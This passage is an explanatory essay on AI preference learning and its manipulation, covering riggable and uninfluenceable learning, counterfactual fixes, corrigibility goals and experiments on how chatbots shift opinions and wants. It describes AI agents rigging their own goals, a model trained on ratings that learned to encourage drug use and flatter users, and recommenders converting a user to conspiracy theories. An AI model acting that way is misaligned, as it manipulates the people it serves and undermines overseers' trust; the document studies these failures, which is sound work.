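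P(goal | history) = sum over every possible world of P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

This is the independence test in mathematical form, and the original assistance game passes it automatically.

Unriggable learning is a weaker property. It requires that, from any point onwards, the agent can't change the goal it should expect to end up with:

sum over every history of P(history | policy) × (average goal after that history) = the same for every policy

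The average makes sense because goals assign numbers to outcomes, so an agent can be half committed to one goal and half to another. A similar rule, called conservation of expected evidence, applies to ordinary evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain may become more or less confident after checking the forecast, but she can't expect it to raise her estimate to 70%, because then she should already believe 70%.

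Instructions that break the rule can sound sensible. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post introducing the paper, uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death. It is told to work out which guard is honest and, once it is 99% sure, to take that guard's answer as final. Suppose it is 98% sure the red guard is honest, expects him to say "cake," and finds death easier to provide. It should then stop investigating, because one more piece of evidence could commit it to providing cake. An agent that had to treat Mara's answer as final once it was sure she understood the question would have a similar reason to explain the question badly.

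### Banker or doctor?

The paper's main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. He asks one parent which he should be and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so becoming a banker is worth 10 if that is his goal, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if that is his goal. He would do better, then, if his goal turned out to be banking. Whether he can arrange that depends on what he believes about his parents.

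| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from his mother | Chance of "banker" from his father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| His parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| His mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

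If his parents agree, there is already a fact about which career they favour, and he learns it whichever parent he asks. If he knows that they disagree, he can choose his career by choosing which parent to ask, and he will ask his mother.

The middle case is still influenceable, even though neither parent is likelier than the other to say "banker." If it weren't, there would be a definite probability, *x*, that banking is the right goal in the world where his mother would say "banker" and his father would say "doctor."

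Suppose he asks his mother and she says "banker." His father's answer is still unknown, so two worlds remain equally likely, one where both parents say "banker" and one where only his mother does. By his rule, he is now certain that banking is the right goal. An average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so x = 1.

Now suppose he asks his father instead and hears "doctor." The world where his parents disagree in this way is again one of two equally likely worlds, but now he is certain that banking is the wrong goal, so x = 0. Since x can't have both this value and the earlier one, his goal can't depend only on the world. When his parents disagree, there is no fact about which career is right for him until he chooses whom to ask.

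The two wordings of the question about Mara's archive are like the two parents. If she would give the same answer to both, the agent can only discover it. But if she would say yes to one and no to the other, and the agent knows this, it can choose her answer by choosing the wording. An indeterminate want is therefore also a problem for independence, because by asking, the agent may settle what the facts about her left open.

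An agent that doesn't know which wording gets which answer is in the middle case, but it probably won't stay there. If the child learns from his father's diary that his father is 90% likely to say "doctor," he can steer the answer by choosing whom to ask, since the chance of "banker" is 50% with his mother and only 10% with his father. Similarly, an assistant that has worked with Mara for a month will have learned which phrasings she tends to agree to.

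### Losing at chess on purpose

Even when an agent can't change how likely each goal is, it may be able to swap them. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and its goal is normally for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses the goal without changing its colour, so that if it plays white, its goal is for black to win.

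The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is 50% whether or not it reverses, so the process is unriggable. But the AI does better by reversing, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning. Suppose it wins half its games when it tries to win and loses nearly all of them when it tries to lose. Reversing its goal then raises its success rate from 50% to almost 100%, but makes it useless to anyone who wanted a good chess player.

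Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with clinical trials in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). Unriggable learning resembles a treatment with no effect on average, and uninfluenceable learning resembles one with no effect on any individual. A drug that kills one patient for every patient it saves doesn't change the survival rate, but it does change what happens to those patients. Reversing the chess goal similarly changes the goal after every toss but leaves the average the same.

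### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the right goal depends only on the world, the goal the agent expects depends only on its current beliefs about which world it is in, and the agent can't expect any plan for gathering evidence to shift those beliefs in a chosen direction.

The reverse is almost true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, which gives the same average goal after every history and therefore recommends the same behaviour. The proof needs a large enough set of possible worlds, and the goals it produces can be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, one such counterpart is:

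| World | Goal |
|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| The parents disagree | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Both parents say "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

If his mother says "banker," two equally likely worlds remain, one from the first row and one from the second, and their average is exactly "banker." The arithmetic works, but it relies on an instruction that parents don't give, which is one and a half times "banker" minus half of "doctor."

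In another version, both parents write down their answers before the child picks a parent, and he then sees both answers. This would tell him exactly which of the four worlds he is in, so the averaging would no longer work. The proof avoids this problem by adding twelve impossible worlds, in which the child's choice changes what his parents have already written.

So the theorem shows that an unriggable agent behaves as if it were tracking some fact, possibly a very contrived one, but not that it is tracking a real fact about anyone. The chess player also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, which behaves the same way and so reverses its goal too. Uninfluenceable learning is therefore reassuring only if the worlds the agent considers could exist.

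Riggable processes can lead an agent to behave in ways that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor," and that visiting his mother loses him 1 point whatever his goal is. He still visits her, because he then gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 he would get after asking his father. Yet the trip was a waste whichever career is right for him. Even if it is banking, he would have done better to become a banker without the trip. An agent that takes up an hour of Mara's time talking her into a tidy folder makes the same mistake, since she would rather have the hour whatever she wants done with her files.

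Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can't happen with an unriggable process. With a riggable one, it may not happen for the agent's actual goals, but there is always a way to replace those goals so that it does, without changing the structure of the learning.

### What she would have said

The paper introduces its proposed repair with the example of a goal written on a note in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone put there an hour ago can't influence that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. But it could instead be told to pursue what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the envelope would have contained otherwise.

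Mara's intention on Tuesday is like the first envelope. The agent may have trouble reading it but can't affect it, so it needs no repair. Her present wishes are like the second envelope, because the agent can affect them before acting on them. The repair is to use the wishes she would have had if the agent had not interfered.

To apply the method, the designers choose a default policy, a fixed way for the agent to behave, such as asking one plain question and then waiting. The right goal in each world is the one the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed the default:

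P(goal | world) = sum over every history of P(history | default policy, world) × P(goal | history)

The agent has to work out what would have happened if it had followed the default, but it doesn't have to actually follow it. If Mara would have answered "keep the archive" to a plain question on Tuesday, then the goal is to keep it, so the agent gains nothing by praising tidy folders on Wednesday.

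Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a simulated robot can walk to its mother, its father, some money or a stethoscope. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Reaching the money earns a banker 10, and reaching the stethoscope earns a doctor 1. A robot that never asks either parent which to become gives the two careers equal weight. The standard robot adopts the answer of the first parent it meets, while the counterfactual robot's goal is whatever its mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The researchers also used the mother's answer to judge which goal was right.

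| What the robot believes | What the standard robot does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by its mother's answer | Counterfactual robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker," father "doctor" | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Parents answer independently | Asks its father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
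| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks its father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot already knows what its mother would say, but it walks to her anyway because her answer doesn't count until she gives it. The second row is more worrying. The robot knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids them both and takes the money. It scores well by its own mixed goal but badly by the goal it would have had if it had asked.

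These results illustrate the definitions but are a weak test of the repair. The researchers scored every robot by the goal they had given the counterfactual robot, so that robot was bound to do well. They could have used the father's answer as the standard instead, and nothing in the grid determines which parent is right.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compare the repair with direct learning, the approach used in the assistance game. Direct learning is also uninfluenceable, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusions, because the usual model of how people behave doesn't account for the agent tampering with the evidence. If Mara asks for a tidy folder because the agent just talked her into it, the agent may conclude that she already wanted one.

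A counterfactual agent can in principle correct for this by learning what causes Mara to say things, then working out what she would have said without the persuasion. This works only if the same causes operate in both situations, which nobody can check by repeating Tuesday without the persuasion. Everitt and colleagues also point out that both kinds of agent still have an incentive to gather information, and might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. For example, an agent that needs to know what Mara would have said on Tuesday has a reason to read her private messages.

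### A want that didn't exist yet

The repair works best when Mara already had a settled view, because she would have given the same answer to almost any fair default question. The designers' choice of question then hardly matters.

Even if Mara had never thought about the archive, there may be a fact about how she would have answered a particular question on Tuesday. But she would have said yes to one wording and no to another, and the designers have to choose one for the default policy. The agent can't influence the result after that, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but the designers have already influenced the result by choosing the wording. In one of their experiments on stated preferences, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people by changing only the question. A default question would influence Mara in the same sort of way, and if it sounded neutral, it could be hard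 to recognise as a choice that someone made for her.

So the repair can give an agent a definite, independent goal even when the person had no definite want. This helps prevent manipulation, but the goal comes partly from the person and partly from whoever wrote the question.

Wants that form during the work are a harder problem. Mara, for example, came to care about file dates once a clean-up had reset them. If the agent had only asked its plain question on Tuesday, the dates wouldn't have changed and she would never have mentioned them. Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore an update that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy, so the agent could reasonably conclude that Mara's complaint has no bearing on its goal.

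The designers could choose a longer default, in which the agent does a small, careful clean-up and then asks her what she thinks. The agent's goal would then be what she would have said after seeing some results. This seems better, but a sample clean-up also influences her, and different samples would draw her attention to different things. Any default that lets her learn from the agent's work also changes her in some way.

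In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a person's goal while she is still learning to pursue it, without assuming that she already acts well. They prove that some methods work under certain conditions, but they assume that she has an underlying goal from the start and only gets better at achieving it. Those methods would help an agent interpret Mara's clumsy first attempts at filing, but they would help less if she learned halfway through that she cares about dates.

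Mara could also keep the power to change the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can influence how they modify it. To avoid that, the designers must settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and even as a "parent." For Mara's agent, they would have to decide whether a leading question counts as asking her.

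Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change how it learns. It then has no reason to encourage or resist such a change, and if Mara finds that it is ignoring her, she can replace its learning process. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) builds goals with a related aim. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block updates without losing any reward, so it has nothing to gain by blocking them. Agents with these goals accepted correction in small grid worlds, as did language models that received the goal in a prompt.

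Both ideas make it easier for Mara to correct the agent about the file dates. But with either one, the agent's earlier work may still have shaped her correction, and that influence is hard to call a defect when the work has taught her something.

### Drugged into smiling

Koen Holtman, who works on similar mathematical models, objected in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* that the central property doesn't do what its name suggests. Suppose an agent's goal is to make its human teacher smile as much as possible, and the learning process assigns this goal a probability of 1 whatever happens. Nothing the agent does can change the goal, so the process is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because the goal is the same in every world. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

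One could reply that the fault lies with the goal of maximising smiles. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the process that sets an agent's reward from exploiting a badly designed reward, and say that their methods address only tampering. On this view, an agent that pursues a badly chosen goal is no evidence against those methods.

That is a fair defence of the theorems, but the objection applies to more than one silly goal. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone can combine a learning process and its possible goals into a single fixed goal that leads to the same behaviour. For example, the child's fixed goal could give him 10 points for becoming a banker if the parent he asked said "banker," and 1 point for becoming a doctor if that parent said "doctor." He would then have nothing to learn about his goal, and nothing could influence it, but he would still go to his mother.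 You can't tell from the combined goal whether the original process was riggable, so the paper assesses the learning process rather than the resulting behaviour.

The same trick works for Mara's agent. "Do whatever Mara is asking for by the end of the day" can be a single fixed goal, known from the start, so learning it is uninfluenceable in the formal sense. But an agent that pursues this goal still has an incentive to talk her into wanting something easy.

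A similar ambiguity arises in research on real manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies models that manipulate users into giving good ratings without helping them. It calls this "feedback gaming" because the models seem to exploit a flaw in the users' feedback rather than change the users in a lasting way, but it accepts that the mathematics allows either description.

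Passing the formal test therefore isn't enough to show that an AI has no reason to manipulate anyone, because that also depends on what its goal is about. An agent whose goal is "Mara is pleased on Friday" has a good reason to influence Mara's mind, whereas one whose goal is "The archive is still on the disk on Friday" has no reason to, except to stop her from deleting it. But people often want an assistant to aim for something like their being pleased, because one that ignored whether they were pleased would miss most of what they never thought to mention.

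Holtman suggested separating the person's state of mind from the rest of the world in the model. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does something like this, and treats the counterfactual repair as a special case. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples. The agent chooses its actions as if the delicate part would develop the way it would have under some default action, so it gets no credit for results it achieves by changing that part.

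In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 and the short route is worth 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to clear the way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so it sees no gain in pushing and takes the long route. It still takes the short route if the person falls in by accident.

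Treating the teacher's mood as delicate would give the agent no credit for her smiles, so it would have no reason to earn them, either with the drug or by being helpful. An agent whose only goal is smiles would then have no reason to do anything. Farquhar and colleagues' method needs a goal that is still worth pursuing when the agent ignores its effects on the person's mind, such as putting the files where she can find them.

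An AI can still change what someone wants after its reason to do so has been removed. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate, which removes the system's reason to change them, slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it, and the recommendations didn't become noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Mara's agent could likewise make her like tidy folders just by showing her one every morning, even if it had nothing to gain from her liking them.

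## If an AI has changed what someone wants, which wants count?

Suppose Mara's agent has shown her a tidy folder every morning for a month, and she now wants the old drafts gone. A month ago she wanted to keep them. Both wants are really hers, and an agent that acts on one goes against the other. How often this problem will come up depends on how much AI systems change people. Recent experiments have measured this fairly well for opinions and less precisely for wants.

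### How far AI changes opinions

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and had 19 language models try to persuade them on 707 issues. People rated their agreement with political statements out of 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people who talked to one version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the side it argued for. GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points. The researchers followed up some of the GPT-4o conversations a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

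But these people had agreed to discuss politics with a machine that researchers had told to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Those users' views moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction compared with those of people whose chatbot was unmodified. In a vote, that would be about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A separate group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their views 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points in a vote.

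Part of the reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never came across the argument. Even among those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention in a chat about household bills evidently changes opinions much less than a whole conversation does. In a side test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

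Writing assistants can influence people without conversing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments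 as a list had less effect. In the second, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand and again found a shift, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers didn't measure how long the shift lasted. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced."

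All these experiments measure opinions, which aren't quite wants. Someone who supports a basic income wants the government to adopt it, but a chatbot can win her support by convincing her that it would reduce poverty, which changes her beliefs and not what she cares about. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour and found sizeable effects on it, but people also act differently when only their beliefs have changed.

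### How far AI changes wants

Two recent studies measure wants more directly. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend its users. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

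At the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People who talked to the friendlier versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that gap widened over the month. They became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, too. So they liked the friendly model less over time but wanted it more, and the four weeks had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

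In two experiments with 944 people in the final analysis, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then assigned them a partner at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had a short conversation with an AI every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

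This is probably the best evidence that an AI can change what someone wants, but the change could also be ordinary learning, since a person who has never confided in a machine doesn't know what it's like. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's, but the others may have learned that it was less bad than they feared.

The change can also make other things less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect in a three-week study of people using flattering chatbots.

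Evidence about commercial assistants is weaker because their users aren't compared with a control group. Ghafouri and colleagues note that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its assistant too flattering. They also describe reports of users whose delusions grew as an assistant kept affirming them. These cases show that commercial assistants flatter people, but we can't tell from them how much the assistant changed anyone, since some of these users might have become deluded anyway.

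### What models learn from approval

In most of these experiments, researchers made the model persuasive or friendly on purpose. A model can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users told the model they were tempted to take drugs and rated it well if it encouraged them. The model gave responsible advice at first, but it learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

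When only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and manipulate them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often found nothing unusual. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, have since studied what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a model on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were to blame in a quarrel. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of users who wanted validation, the model cleared 3 to 4 percentage points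 more of the posters who *were* to blame.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across the runs that included validation-seekers, the model cleared guilty posters 13 percentage points more often than before training, and 11 points more often when they had asked to be told if they were wrong. When users stated their goals during training, the model flattered those who wanted flattery and was stricter with most others. Both studies used simulated users, so they show what this kind of training rewards but not how much real people change. Still, Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that a model could flatter Mara even though she had asked it not to, because other users like flattery.

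### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In an assistance game, what a person wants is a number, θ, that nothing the AI does can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also by Carroll and colleagues, drops that assumption. It lets θ stand for everything about the person that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can then change the person as well as the world:

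P(next world, next θ | world, θ, action)

Each value of θ has its own scoring of the AI's actions, so the same action can score well under Monday's θ and badly under Friday's. The model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob scores each showing at −100, while the believer scores it at +100. We assume the natural Bob scores doing nothing at 0.

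Suppose the AI tries to maximise Bob's approval moment by moment. The natural Bob judges the first showing, and the believer judges all the rest. Over n steps the total is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

The AI's net gain from converting him is zero over two steps, 100 over three, and 800 over ten. If it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is therefore to convert him, even though he would have scored those ten showings at −1,000 beforehand. Recommender systems that learn from clicks work roughly this way, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

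Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result than Bob's case, about a person who can change once and can't change back. If the AI can satisfy the changed person better, on average, than it could ever satisfy the original one, it has an incentive to change her once it plans far enough ahead. Shortening how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets a click at once, and only a system that plans further ahead would account for clickbait making people trust its recommendations less.

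The obvious alternative is for the AI to keep following the preferences it first learned from Bob. If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will convert him again. This is called lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not end it, since the AI has kept him a believer and he will ask for more.

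An AI that follows someone's first preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always longed to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that goes by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores every day of it at −10 once he is a poet.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for a person who can change, and find that each one fails somewhere.

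| Definition | Whose judgment counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back over everything | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in whatever she began with, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
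| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping her improve on that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave her wants to develop as they would have without it | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Still favours clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
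| Privileged reward | One version of the person whose judgment somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change her into another |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person she could become | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

The natural shifts definition is close to the counterfactual repair for influenceable learning, and the privileged one covers idealisation.

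ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. The AI may act only if every version of the person likes the result at least as much as she would have liked the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for any version without being worse for another. This could work quite well for Mara, who wanted to keep the drafts before the agent influenced her and wanted a tidy folder afterwards. If the agent compresses the drafts into one file, neither version of her should mind, but deleting them would fail because the earlier Mara objects.

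Leaving Bob alone is the only policy that satisfies the rule. This favors the natural Bob, who gets everything he wants, over the believer, who gets nothing. The rule uses what would happen without the AI as its standard, which is reasonable if the AI is a threat but less so if it acts as a therapist.

### Knowing everything about Bob

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's case is an example because he has two possible sets of preferences. By one, the AI should never show him conspiracy theories, and by the other it always should, regardless of which set he has at the time.

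The example gives the AI complete information about how each Bob scores every action and what turns one Bob into the other. In real life, it would have to learn this from evidence and might get it wrong. But even an AI that learned it perfectly would have to decide which Bob to serve. What each Bob wants is determinate, and the example assumes the AI can detect it, but that doesn't settle which Bob's wants have authority.

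Some changes in a person don't create this problem. If the believer didn't care whether he saw more conspiracy theories, leaving Bob alone would be best by both sets of preferences, so the AI wouldn't have to choose between them.

Whether the natural Bob's preferences should win depends on the story. Suppose the AI is urging Bob to practise the piano. He hates the idea at first and scores it at −100. Once he has started, he loves it and scores each session at +100, though he loses the taste for it whenever he stops. The numbers are the same as before, yet many people would now side with the later Bob. So the AI can't tell from the scores alone which kind of case it's in.

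A defender of the reduction can reasonably reply that the two stories differ in facts that the scores leave out. For example, conspiracy theories are mostly false, while piano practice doesn't require Bob to believe anything false. Facts about how he changed, together with what he wanted before and after, might settle which want counts, but only with a rule for which kinds of change are acceptable. Bob might have such a rule, which would be one more fact about him, but the believer in conspiracy theories might have a different one.

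### Which influences are acceptable?

One candidate rule is that influence is acceptable if the person agreed to it beforehand. This explains why we don't object when a therapist changes how a patient feels about her mother. But consent means less if it doesn't help people protect themselves. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people before they started writing that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who were told nothing. Someone who accepts a biased assistant because she expects to resist its bias hasn't agreed to have her views changed by it.

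Requiring consent would also rule out some good influences. A child can't agree in advance to become someone who loves novels, because he doesn't yet know what that would be like. And if a person's earlier self can veto every change, she could lock in her first preferences, as happened with Bob.

One possible test is whether the person approves of the change afterwards. If Mara regrets a change, that's a good sign that something went wrong, but her being pleased is much weaker evidence that nothing did. Waiting does reveal some problems. Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions overestimated how engaging people would find a friendly model a month later, so a developer who asked only on the first day would get the wrong answer. But the believing Bob is delighted with his conversion, as a brainwasher's victims would be. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*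 (2025) found that people trusted a flattering model more and preferred it, even though it risked changing their judgment and behaviour for the worse.

A third rule allows influence only through true information. This would presumably exclude a good deal of what now makes models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. That instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

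But an agent can mislead Mara without saying anything false, by telling her only the advantages of a tidy folder. And plenty of acceptable influence involves no information, as when people come to love opera because a friend keeps taking them.

The last test is whether the same method would have worked for any content. Carlsmith's novel passes, but ordinary salesmanship doesn't. If an agent could have made Mara want a full archive just as easily as a tidy folder, her new want probably owes more to the agent's skill than to anything good about tidy folders. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant does badly on this test because it favoured social media for some people and opposed it for others, and each group's opinions moved in the same direction as the assistant's suggestions.

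The openly persuasive conversations in Velez and colleagues' experiment are harder to interpret. The chatbot argued against a basic income with people who supported it and for one with people who didn't, and both groups moved towards the chatbot's position, by 0.42 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively. This could mean that its technique works for any position. But if most people had previously heard only their own side's arguments, it would be reasonable for both groups to move when they heard the other side's.

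Developers could run this test on their own products by having the agent praise tidy folders to half its users, chosen at random, and full archives to the rest. If each half came to want what it had heard praised, the praise would be the main cause of those preferences. The experiment would show this only for users on average, so it couldn't show whether Mara would have come to want whichever option she heard praised.

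These rules can conflict in a single case. Suppose the agent's praise of tidy folders was true, and Mara is glad of the result. But she never agreed to be influenced, and the agent could just as easily have persuaded her to want a full archive. The praise satisfies two rules and breaks two, so the verdict depends on which rules matter most. That probably varies with the relationship. A teacher has to rely more on later approval, because pupils can't consent to values they don't yet understand. An assistant hired to sort files could easily have asked first, so it has less excuse for skipping consent.

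### Governing how wants form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think AI developers should stop treating influence on wants as a fault to remove. People's wants come in layers, from passing urges to lifelong values. They change with age, hunger and circumstances, and they form partly through the tools people use, so an AI that someone talks to every day can't avoid influencing what that person wants. If developers ignore this influence and only try to satisfy a user's requests, they can't tell a system that respects the user from one that has trained the user to want what it offers. Kanwal and Tran therefore think developers should decide which changes are acceptable and build in limits. They compare this to schools and public health campaigns, which already shape people's wants openly.

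In their proposal, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- Its actions shouldn't set her urges against her deeper commitments.
- She should endorse how things went, judged by the preferences she ends up with.
- Her wants shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Factual errors behind her wants shouldn't grow.
- The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

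Using the constraints together handles Bob's case well, because one can catch what another misses. After his conversion, Bob endorses it, so the second constraint doesn't rule it out. But the conversion also moves him far from the baseline and gives him many false beliefs, and either is enough to rule it out.

Mara's folder is harder, because she has no false beliefs about it and approves of the result. The decision rests mostly on the limit on how far her wants may move, which is roughly

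sum over time of (distance between her wants with the AI and under the baseline) ≤ B

where B is a fixed budget. Suppose we can measure how much she values tidiness out of ten, and B is 3.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total distance from the agent's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Baseline: no assistant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Baseline: a human assistant who likes order | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

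The agent's influence is twice the budget when measured against having no assistant, but well within the budget when measured against a tidy-minded human. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and suggest a human tutor as one possibility for education. That's sensible, but it means whoever picks the baseline largely decides whether the agent has done anything wrong.

Because the rule sums Mara's distance from the baseline over the weeks, it can, as written, also penalise useful learning more than a brief manipulation. Suppose Mara learns from the agent in the first week that file dates matter, and goes on caring about them. If this puts her 1 point from the baseline, it adds 1 to the sum every week, and the sum exceeds the budget in the fourth. If the agent instead manipulates her into a 2-point change that wears off after a week, the sum rises by only 2. A second limit,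 on the distance at any one moment, would stop the manipulation if it were set below 2, but lasting lessons would still add just as much to the sum.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget for others to settle, and say that each choice reflects a view about values as well as facts. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone with an addiction, who may need her wants to change. They report no experiments. Measuring a person's wants precisely enough to apply a budget would be difficult, because people's answers vary so much with the question.

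A deeper problem is that we don't know how to measure what the AI is supposed to improve. The proposal assumes that a person has a true level of well-being, made up partly of satisfied preferences and partly of objective flourishing. If we could measure that, we could determine which version of Bob was better off. Instead, we have to rely mostly on the constraints, and somebody has to choose them.

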